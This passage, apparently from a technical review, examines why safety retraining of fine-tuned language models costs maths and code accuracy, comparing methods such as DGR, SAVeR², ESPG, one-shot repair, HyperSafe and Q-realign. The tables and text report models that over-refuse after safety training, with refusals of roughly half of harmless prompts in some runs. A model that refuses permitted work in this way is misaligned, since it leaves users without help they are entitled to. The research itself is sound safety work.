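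Another difference is that Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight matrices' output directions ($b$ in a rank-1 update), while Mou and colleagues compared their input directions ($a$). A safety update could push a layer's output in a direction that maths also uses, but only for harmful requests. Maths would then be unaffected, because $a \cdot x$ would be close to zero on every maths problem.

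Ponkshe and colleagues' final test bears on whether such an $a$ exists. They compared the hidden states for maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The states for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems, so the researchers found no separate region for harmful requests.

Even so, inputs that share most of their directions can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every maths problem produces the hidden state (5, 1) and every harmful request produces (5, −1). These vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. But if $a$ is (0.1, −0.5), then $a \cdot x$ is 0 for the maths problems and 1 for the harmful requests. An overlap score dominated by the large first coordinate would barely reflect this difference. Real hidden states vary much more from one prompt to the next, so the two groups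 are unlikely to separate this completely.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman came closest to testing whether overlap causes the remaining loss. They found that LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning's did, and tried to reduce the overlap further in the 14B model. Penalising overlap during training made no significant difference to the trade-off. They then took a finished rank-4 update and removed everything that overlapped with the 64 strongest input and output directions of each original matrix. This made the model less safe, so they strengthened what remained of the update. The best version beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA and gave a slightly better trade-off on MBPP, but a slightly worse one on HumanEval. Some of the overlap seemed to harm reasoning, but removing it also removed part of what made the model refuse.

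## The view that the cost comes from training on text unlike the model's own

Whether a developer uses LoRA or full fine-tuning, safety training usually has the model imitate refusals written by a person, an older chatbot or a much larger reasoning model. On this view, training on another author's text causes most of the loss in maths and code performance. While the model learns to refuse, it also picks up that author's phrasing and way of thinking, and carries them over to maths and code. If that is right, training on refusals in the model's own words should avoid most of the loss, even when training can change every weight.

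### Why unfamiliar text could do more harm

A model gives each possible next token a raw score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training text has probability $p$, supervised fine-tuning pushes its score up with a strength of

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The push is 0.1 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 0.99, about ten times as strong, for one to which it gave 0.01. A refusal written by another author contains many tokens that the model didn't expect, so much of the training goes into phrasing unrelated to safety.

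The model's own text pushes the weights much less. Averaged over all the answers $y$ that the model might give to a prompt, the push is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

When a model trains on its own answers, the average gradient is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Training on a large, unfiltered sample of those answers would therefore barely change the weights. That can't restore safety, because the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests are often harmful. A developer has to favour safe answers, either by having the model rewrite existing refusals or by letting it answer freely and rewarding the safe answers.

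### DGR: the same refusals in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* uses a rewriting method called DGR. It starts from an existing safety dataset in which each example has a request, a chain of thought and an answer. The model that needs safety training rewrites the chain of thought and the answer separately, following a short instruction to express each in its own words. In one published example, DirectRefusal's stock thought "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question."

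A rewrite may fail because the model never finishes thinking, so DGR sets a limit of 5,000 tokens. The model may also comment on the rewriting task instead of doing it, so a filter searches for words such as "rephrase" and "paraphrase". If a rewrite fails either check, DGR keeps the original text, so a rewritten dataset can still contain some text that isn't the model's own. DGR then trains the model on the dataset with ordinary supervised training.

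The DGR team tried this on DirectRefusal and two other datasets. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons for several paragraphs, quotes the relevant safety policy and then gives a short answer. R1-ACT has 959 examples, 100 of them harmless. The reasoning in each example covers what the request means, then whether it is harmful, and then, only if it is harmless, how to solve it. For harmful requests, the reasoning ends with a fixed sentence and the answer is empty.

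They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with full fine-tuning. They used the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues' safety tax experiment. In the table, the figure for safe answers is an average over three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the harmful score is on BeaverTails.

| s1.1-7B | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA | Safe answers | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
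| Before safety training | 81.0 | 81.4 | 39.9 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, raw | 26.6 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 71.1 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, raw | 66.3 | 54.3 | 31.3 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 69.7 | 64.4 | 34.8 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, raw | 35.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 60.0 | 59.0 | 31.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting prevented about 80% of the loss on both maths tests. The model became slightly less safe, mainly on jailbreaks, where safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. This drop in safety is too small to explain a 55-point difference on MATH500.

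Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1. Average accuracy over four reasoning tests (the three in the table and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) rose by 3.4 points, from 40.7 to 44.1. This fits the view, since a reasoning model wrote STAR-1 and its text was probably closer to s1.1-7B's own from the start. But the gain is small enough to be partly noise. In a separate test, changing two words of the rewriting instruction moved the average for DirectRefusal by 2.2 points and the MATH500 score by 7.4.

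Even with rewritten data, the model lost a good deal of reasoning ability. Its average had been 57.8 before safety training, and it ended at 48.7 with DirectRefusal, 44.1 with STAR-1 and 42.3 with R1-ACT. (The aligned model's scores in these tests look too low to be reliable, so the share of gain kept would mean little here.)

The larger s1.1-32B showed the same pattern. Training on raw DirectRefusal data lowered its GSM8K score from 94.1 to 58.1 and its MATH500 score from 92.6 to 74.4. With rewritten data, the scores were 88.3 and 85.0. The share of safe answers to jailbreaks was 91.6% with raw data and 82.0% with rewritten data, so rewriting lost more of the safety gain at this size.

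### What the dose experiments show

The DGR team tested their explanation by varying how much of the training text was unlike the model's own. They first trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 raw DirectRefusal examples. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. They then kept the total at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

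In both experiments they also measured how much the model's writing had changed. They gave s1.1-7B the MATH500 problems before and after safety training and compared the two sets of answers by word overlap and similarity of meaning. The less the new answers resembled the old ones, the lower the accuracy.

This correlation is weak evidence of cause, because the similarity scores come from the model's answers to maths problems after training. A model that gives up on a problem, or refuses it, writes something unlike its original solution and also gets the problem wrong. Similarity and accuracy would therefore fall together whatever caused the damage. A better test would measure how unlikely the safety examples were under the original model, before any training, and check whether that predicts the loss in performance.

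The first experiment also can't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of more training, because adding raw examples adds training steps. Most of those steps may have been unnecessary, since ten examples were enough to bring back most refusals. The second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the number of examples fixed. The two experiments should give the same accuracy after training on 600 raw examples, but one gave 16.4% and the other 29.0%. The DGR team don't explain the difference.

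### What else rewriting changes

Rewriting makes the text both more familiar to the model and more varied. When a model rewrites each example separately, much of the stock wording in DirectRefusal and R1-ACT should disappear. These two datasets gained most from rewriting, 30.2 and 21.2 points on average, while STAR-1, which has no stock sentence, gained 3.4. Removing repetition could therefore explain the pattern as well as familiarity does.

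Rewriting also changes length and tone. A published STAR-1 example originally began with thinking aloud about what the user wanted. The rewritten version is a compact summary, with labels for the safety decision and the response plan. The instruction to rephrase a text produces this summary style, so although the model wrote the new version itself, it may not resemble the way the model thinks when it solves a problem.

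The DGR experiments don't include the obvious control, which is to have a different model rewrite the same examples under the same instructions. If that worked equally well, variety or style would be the better explanation. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison between SafeChain and GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, but those answers also lacked long chains of thought, so authorship wasn't the only difference.

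Over-refusal could also account for some of the loss. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest. It answered 49.8% of them after training on the raw DirectRefusal data, 49.2% after STAR-1 and 81.2% after R1-ACT. The DGR team found that the models kept repeating stock phrases from the safety data, and thought this explained the low word overlap on MATH500. If so, the models were refusing some of the maths problems. But refusals can't explain all of the loss, because the R1-ACT model refused the fewest harmless prompts and still lost much more accuracy than the STAR-1 model.

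### Whether LoRA removes the rest of the loss

The DGR team also trained s1.1-7B with rank-16 QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model scored 82.9 on GSM8K and 80.8 on MATH500, almost the same as before safety training. 98.7% of its answers were safe, and its harmful score was 4.7.

Full fine-tuning on the same rewritten data had lowered those maths scores by 10 and 16 points. Familiar text alone therefore wasn't enough to protect maths, and LoRA seems to have removed the rest of the loss. But the learning rate was also five times lower with QLoRA, so the low rank may not be the only reason.

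Testing whether rewriting still matters with LoRA requires a QLoRA run on the raw data. The DGR team report one, which scored 81.0 on GSM8K and 78.8 on MATH500. But safety didn't improve, and the scores on all three sets of harmful requests matched the untrained model's to the decimal. If this result is right, LoRA can learn refusals from rewritten text but not from raw text. That is hard to believe, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 LoRA restored safety with raw DirectRefusal. The run may have failed, or the test may have used the wrong model.

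Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result also counts against the view itself, because their models kept nearly all of their reasoning ability despite being trained on the raw data. Unfamiliar text evidently doesn't always do great harm, though it can when training changes every weight at a high learning rate.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader contributes scores rather than text to imitate, so the wording remains the model's own.

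*SAVeR²* uses a common version of this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of four answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_4$. Each answer gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are 4, 4, 2 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

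Training therefore needs prompts on which the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly. The SAVeR² team scored the model on each candidate prompt in advance and defined the difficulty $d$ as 1 minus the average reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They discarded the easiest tenth and sampled the rest with weights proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d - d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where $d^*$ is the average difficulty of the remaining prompts and $s$ is their spread. Prompts of medium difficulty are thus the most likely to appear. When the team picked prompts at random instead, training failed to settle.

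Before reinforcement learning, SAVeR² uses a short supervised warm-up on 100 harmful prompts with reasoning and refusals from a stronger model, so some of its training text is not the model's own. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, supervised training raised average safety only from 44.0 to 49.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 92.8. For the 1.5B version, supervised training raised it from 31.0 to 72.5 and reinforcement learning to 82.7, so at that size most of the safety gain may have come from imitating the stronger model.

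### SAVeR²'s rewards and its protection for maths

The reward for a harmful request has four parts, each from 0 to 1. GPT-4o checks that the reasoning assesses the risk, that neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful content, that the two agree, and that the refusal offers something useful. SAVeR² calls these rewards verifiable, but they are a language model's judgements. People agreed with GPT-4o's grades in 90% to 94% of cases. Maths and code have stricter checks, because a program can compare the final answer or run the tests.

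The training data also includes maths and programming problems, and the method adjusts the safety updates so that they don't work against them. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. If $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. SAVeR² then replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

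which is the closest vector to $g_s$ that no longer conflicts with $g_r$. Suppose $g_s = (3, -4)$ and $g_r = (1, 2)$. Their product is $3 - 8 = -5$, and the squared length of $g_r$ is 5, so the adjusted gradient is $(3, -4) + (1, 2) = (4, -2)$. Its product with $g_r$ is zero.

The SAVeR² team prove that the total loss of reasoning performance over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t^2\, \lVert \tilde{g}_s^t + \beta g_r^t\rVert^2$$

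Here $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, $\beta$ is the weight on reasoning, and $L$ is the upper limit on how sharply the reasoning loss can curve. Smaller steps make the bound tighter, but nobody knows $L$ for a real model, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many points a model would drop.

SAVeR² also weakens its own protection of reasoning by calculating $g_r$ only from the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety gradient. It does this to keep as much of the safety gradient as possible. The adjusted gradient can still conflict with the discarded problems, which are the ones the safety update would harm most.

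### How SAVeR² compares with imitation

The SAVeR² team tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared their method with supervised training on STAR-1 and with plain GRPO, which rewarded safe answers using a single safety score. In the table, "jailbreaks" is the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak, and "general" is the average score on AIME 2024, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU.

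| Training | 1.5B: jailbreaks | 1.5B: general | 7B: jailbreaks | 7B: general | 14B: jailbreaks | 14B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 | 85.6 | 43.5 | 89.6 | 61.5 | 92.8 | 68.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 93.2 | 44.2 | 99.2 | 61.8 | 95.2 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 98.0 | 47.4 | 98.4 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 73.8 |

Plain GRPO trains on the model's own answers and STAR-1 on DeepSeek-R1's, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the view. The 14B results support it, since that model lost 0.9 points with GRPO and 4.7 with STAR-1. But the 7B model lost about four points with either method.

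SAVeR² did better than both, and maths scores held up well. On MATH500, the 7B model went from 92.8 to 93.1, the 14B model from 94.0 to 93.2 and the 1.5B model from 79.8 to 77.8. Code results were less consistent. The 7B model's HumanEval score rose slightly, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 to 33.7, meaning it solved ten fewer of the 166 problems.

Some of this success came from the maths and programming problems in the training data. Without them, the 7B model scored 90.6 on MATH500 and 30.1 on LiveCodeBench. Without the gradient adjustment, it scored 90.6 and 32.5. Training on maths may also hide some of the performance lost to safety training. To measure that drop, the developer would need to compare SAVeR² with the same reinforcement learning on maths and code alone. The SAVeR² team use that comparison to define the performance lost in a single step, but their main results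 compare the finished model with the starting one.

Over-refusal is a bigger concern. The safety scores in the main results match those of a version that refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, and the share of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The maths and code scores appear to come from the version that refused more.

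The STAR-1 results also help to explain the DGR experiment. Training on STAR-1 lowered the DeepSeek 7B model's MATH500 score by only 2.4 points, but in the DGR tests it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 27 points. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 text, and the DeepSeek 7B model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the new text should have resembled its earlier training data. The same was true of DeepSeek-32B, which lost little when trained on SafeChain. The STAR-1 and DGR studies probably also used different training settings, so this resemblance may explain only part of the gap.

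The SAVeR² paper also applies the method to the full 671B DeepSeek-R1. On a benchmark that checks the reasoning as well as the answer, the share of harmful requests whose risks the model correctly identified rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The paper doesn't give its maths or code scores.

### ESPG: searching with random changes

Evolution strategies also learn from scores but need no gradients. A developer adds random noise to the weights to make many slightly different copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a method called ESPG. Because ESPG never calculates gradients, it needs no more graphics memory than running the model does.

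Each round starts with 30 noisy copies. Every copy answers ten prompts from a set of only 30, half of them harmful and half harmless. If $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$ and $z_i$ is its score relative to the other copies, in standard deviations, the update direction is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

A weight therefore goes up if the copies in which it was higher tended to score better. The full update is

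$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\hat{g}_t - \alpha\lambda(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

The last term is an anchor, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With Latif and colleagues' settings, $\alpha\lambda$ is 0.005, so each round undoes 0.5% of the movement so far. After 150 rounds, less than half of the first update remains.

The reward for a harmful request depends on two grades from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (complete harmful help), one for the answer and one for the visible reasoning:

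$$0.75\cdot\frac{5 - g_{\text{answer}}}{4} + 0.25\cdot\frac{5 - g_{\text{reasoning}}}{4}$$

If a model's refusal is graded 1 but its reasoning reveals something harmful and is graded 3, the reward is $0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875$. For harmless requests, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is, so refusing earns nothing. A response without a final answer also earns nothing.

Latif and colleagues train the model with a safety prompt, an instruction to check each request and refuse harmful ones. Without it, all the copies might answer a difficult request unsafely, and their scores would not indicate how to change the model. They remove the prompt for testing because people who download an open model may not use one.

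### ESPG's results and its comparison with GRPO

Latif and colleagues tested ESPG on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. They sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts and counted a response as unsafe if either its reasoning or its final answer gave real help with the harmful request. They tested maths on 200 competition problems.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Maths accuracy |
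|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5 | not reported |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| Evolution strategies without the anchor | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| ESPG | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

ESPG made the model about as safe as Qwen2.5-3B, and the model got only one fewer maths problem right. The anchor helped with safety as well as maths. Without it, the reduction in unsafe answers was small enough to be due to chance.

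The model trained with GRPO got ten more problems wrong than the original model and was hardly any safer. GRPO also trains on the model's own answers, so this is another case in which training on them didn't protect maths performance, although a gap of ten problems in 200 could be partly luck. GRPO earned the highest reward during training, when the safety prompt was present, so the model may have learned to follow that prompt rather than to refuse without it.

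The comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies are better than GRPO in general. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts, 800 of them harmful, while ESPG used 30. ESPG generated 90,000 answers during training, compared with 19,200 for GRPO. Latif and colleagues also tried GRPO with smaller sets of prompts, but none of those runs restored safety to a comparable degree. They acknowledge that they can't credit the optimiser because the data and budgets differed.

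ESPG's small maths loss is also hard to explain under the low-rank view. Random noise changes each weight matrix in every direction at once, so ESPG should have done badly if the number of directions determined the damage. Its steps are small and the anchor limits how far they can add up, so the model's closeness to its starting weights might explain the result, regardless of rank or how familiar the text was.

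Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, on one model, and used a single maths test. Claude Opus 4.8 graded both the training answers and the test answers, so ESPG may have learned what that grader scores highly. They had also used the same 200 harmful prompts to check earlier experiments. They didn't run a separate test of over-refusal, and 15 of the 32 harmless requests they had for checking it were in ESPG's training set.

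## The view that safety is suppressed rather than erased

Most of the methods so far treat refusal as an ability that the fine-tuned model has lost and a developer has to restore. Another view is that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them. If so, a very small intervention should restore refusals with almost no loss of maths or code performance, because so little has to change.

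### Evidence that the refusal signal survives

Guo and colleagues describe refusal as a routing problem. In their account, a model learns about harmful subjects before alignment, which then teaches it to turn an internal sign of harm into a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this last step but leaves the internal sign in place.

To look for the sign, they gave a model extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned a copy on 100 Alpaca examples. They gave both versions harmful requests and converted the hidden state after each layer into scores for the first word of the answer. The refusal margin at each layer is the highest score of any word typical of refusals minus the highest score of any word typical of compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, the margin became positive near the last layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle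 and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive. Some form of refusal signal had evidently survived. But they measured only harmful requests, and the scores of words such as "sorry" might rise in the late layers on any request.

They also copied hidden states from the safe version into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, just before the first word of the answer. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Nearly any two versions of a model would give a figure close to 100%, though, because only a simple conversion into word scores comes after the final layer. Copying that state is therefore almost the same as copying the answer.

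Their measurements of the weights also point to the last layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, refusals had become 11.2 times as sensitive to the final layer's down-projection, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Yet Xue and Mirzasoleiman restored safety best by changing the middle layers. Both results could be right if a stronger signal from the middle layers can overcome a fault in the last layers.

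Finally, Guo and colleagues restored some refusals without changing any weights, by making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for a version with only 256. They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have retained that knowledge. But a model that has just written "I'm sorry" is likely to go on to refuse whatever the request was. Adding the phrase to answers to harmless questions would show whether the model still distinguishes them from harmful ones, but Guo and colleagues don't report that test.

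### Recovery from ten examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 Alpaca examples, then brought the harmful score of both back to 0% by training them on 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The DGR team got a similar result with 10 examples on a reasoning model. The table shows scores before and after the 50-example repair. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC-Easy asks school science questions.

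| Model and number of extra refusals | Fine-tuning | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | Full | 30.6 → 32.7 | 64.6 → 68.1 | 56.1 → 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | Full | 27.6 → 28.1 | 66.5 → 55.8 | 57.7 → 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | LoRA | 64.5 → 65.6 | 85.7 → 85.8 | 75.4 → 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | LoRA | 63.2 → 63.6 | 85.2 → 85.2 | 74.4 → 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | Full | 49.3 → 53.6 | 80.2 → 81.0 | 64.9 → 68.1 |
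| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | Full | 48.5 → 50.7 | 78.6 → 65.5 | 66.2 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | LoRA | 71.6 → 72.6 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 78.9 → 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | LoRA | 70.5 → 71.4 | 86.9 → 86.3 | 77.7 → 77.4 |

The repair barely affected the models fine-tuned with LoRA. In the fully fine-tuned models, it raised MMLU scores slightly, but two models lost 10.6 and 13.0 points on BoolQ. The repaired Llama scored 55.8% on BoolQ, not much better than random guessing, which would score about 50%.

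None of these tests measures maths or code. Fine-tuning on Alpaca hadn't taught the models either skill, and the two fully fine-tuned Llama models already scored close to chance on MMLU, so their scores had little room to fall. The tests may also miss over-refusal. Guo and colleagues' testing software normally compares the probabilities of the listed answers instead of asking the model to write one, so a model that had started refusing harmless questions could still score well.

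Fast recovery also doesn't prove that the refusals survived fine-tuning. Ten examples might also teach refusals to a model that had never learned any. Training an unaligned base model on the same examples would test this.

### Recovery from a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the repair to one training example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model apologises, declines, and recommends following security guidelines. Ten passes through the example take a minute or two.

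They chose it from 256 candidates by looking for training data that would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{restored}}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{restored}}\big)$$

plus a small penalty on the number of examples. The restored model should thus answer harmful requests like the aligned model and task prompts like the fine-tuned one. The search uses the aligned model and task data, but Zhang and colleagues reused the same example throughout, so a developer wouldn't need to repeat it.

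The table shows their results with 100 harmful examples mixed into the task data. SQL is a test of writing database queries. Harmful scores are listed in order for the aligned, fine-tuned and restored models.

| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Restored | Share of gain kept | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 100% | 1.5 / 93.6 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 28.5 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 99.6% | 23.6 / 97.0 / 17.3 |
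| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 99% | 12.1 / 96.4 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 26.4 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 99.7% | 1.5 / 96.7 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SQL | 12.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 100% | 23.6 / 98.2 / 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL | 78.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 100% | 12.1 / 99.4 / 10.3 |

The models kept almost all of what fine-tuning had taught them. The SQL result is weaker evidence about code performance than it looks, because the score measures word overlap with a reference query, so a query with one wrong column name would score well even though it would fail.

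The harmful scores give some support to the idea that safety is suppressed. The same example brought each model back to roughly its own original level, so the outcome depended more on the safety the model already had than on what it learned from the example. But all three models ended up somewhat safer than before fine-tuning, so the example must have added some new refusals as well as restoring old ones.

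The choice of example also mattered. A version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 100 harmful examples had a harmful score of 95.2%. Three general refusals each lowered it to 0.3% or less, but a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more examples barely improved safety and made the models noticeably worse at writing database queries.

### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradient, which determines how one training step changes the weights. They found that 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the safety gradient's squared size, depending on the model. The directions in which a single example pushed the weights also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over all 256 candidates, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that different refusals push a model in almost the same direction, so one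 is enough.

The concentration in a few directions would be likely for any short text. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum with one term per token:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how the loss depends on the layer's output there. Each term has rank 1, so a 40-token text can't produce a gradient of rank above 40, whether the text is about security or algebra. The overlap is better evidence, but this kind of score also rises when one set of directions is much larger than the other and happens to contain it.

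They also prove that the number of training steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest safety loss doesn't depend on the number of weights. It grows as

$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}$$

where $r$ is the effective number of directions in which the safety loss curves, $\ell$ is the limit on that curvature, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss, and $\mu$ sets how steep the loss must be away from it. But the low rank isn't needed for this conclusion. With a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/\ell$, each step of ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$. The theorem already assumes that

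$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2 \ge \mu(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)$$

so the excess loss shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \mu\eta$ at every step. This gives the same formula without $r$, which is a better bound. The theorem also covers only the safety loss, so it doesn't explain why maths survives.

### A less favourable test of the same method

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) applied one-example training to models they had fine-tuned on 12 tasks and found much larger losses. Average accuracy fell from 69.3 to 54.0 on Llama-3-8B and from 73.0 to 66.6 on Qwen2-7B. Since the aligned models had averaged 47.7 and 53.4 before fine-tuning, the retrained models kept only 29% and 67% of the average gain from fine-tuning.

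The damage varied by test and model. Llama's score on a physical reasoning test fell by less than a point, but its score on multiple-choice science questions fell from 86.6 to 18.8. That is worse than guessing, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. On competition maths, Llama's score fell from 33.8 to 28.4, below the aligned model's 32.4, while Qwen's rose from 74.4 to 76.1.

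Aliev and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and don't state the settings they used for it. Ten passes over one refusal at too high a learning rate could train the model to refuse generally. Even so, a repair that works well for its designers can evidently remove most of the gain when others apply it.

### HyperSafe: refusing without touching the weights

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. A small side network reads the model's hidden states and gives each request a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

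Training a side network for every new model would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained another network to generate its weights. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 18 tasks and trained a side network for each, using about 7,000 harmful examples along with ordinary task prompts. The generator learned to predict those side networks from a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, which is its average hidden state at each layer $l$ over 50 task prompts:

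$$\mathbf{a}_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{h}_l(x_i)$$

For a new model, a developer computes the fingerprint and runs the generator once, which takes less than a minute. The side network is 3% to 4% the size of the main model.

Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on tasks that the generator hadn't seen. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the models gave harmful answers to between 19% and 31% of requests before HyperSafe was applied, depending on the model and the set of requests. With HyperSafe, the rate was below 1% in every case, and average task accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen.

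The side network can lower a task score only by blocking harmless prompts. If it blocks a fraction $f$ of them, regardless of whether the model would have answered them correctly, accuracy falls from $A$ to $(1-f)A$. Qwen's score on competition maths fell from 74.4 to 74.1, which implies that the side network blocked about 0.4% of the problems. The aligned model had scored 42.2, so 99% of the gain from fine-tuning remained. Llama's score for classifying news articles fell from 94.1 to 90.6, which implies that the side network blocked about 3.7% of them. News often mentions crime and violence, which may explain the false alarms.

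Code could cause similar problems, since many legitimate programming requests resemble requests for hacking tools. But Aliev and colleagues used their code dataset only to train the generator, so HyperSafe's effect on code in an unseen model is unknown.

HyperSafe gives modest support to the idea that models can still recognise harm after fine-tuning. The side network's input was the fine-tuned model's hidden states, which must still carry some information about harm. But the side network has 12 layers of its own and was trained on thousands of harmful examples, so much of the recognition may happen there instead.

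### Q-realign: restoring refusals during compression

Developers often compress a model before releasing it by storing its weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, a step called quantization. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use this step to restore safety too. They first train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the aligned model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. When they compress the fine-tuned model, they choose the scaling and clipping of its numbers to minimise, for each layer,

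$$(1-y)\,\lVert W\mathbf{h} - \hat{W}\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + y\,\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{h}} + b)}\right)$$

The hats mark compressed values, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ define the classifier's boundary. For a harmless prompt, $y = 0$ and only the first term applies, which keeps the layer's output close to what it was before. For a harmful prompt, $y = 1$ and the second term pushes the hidden state further onto the harmful side of the boundary. The procedure needs 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and takes about 40 minutes for a 7B model on a gaming graphics card.

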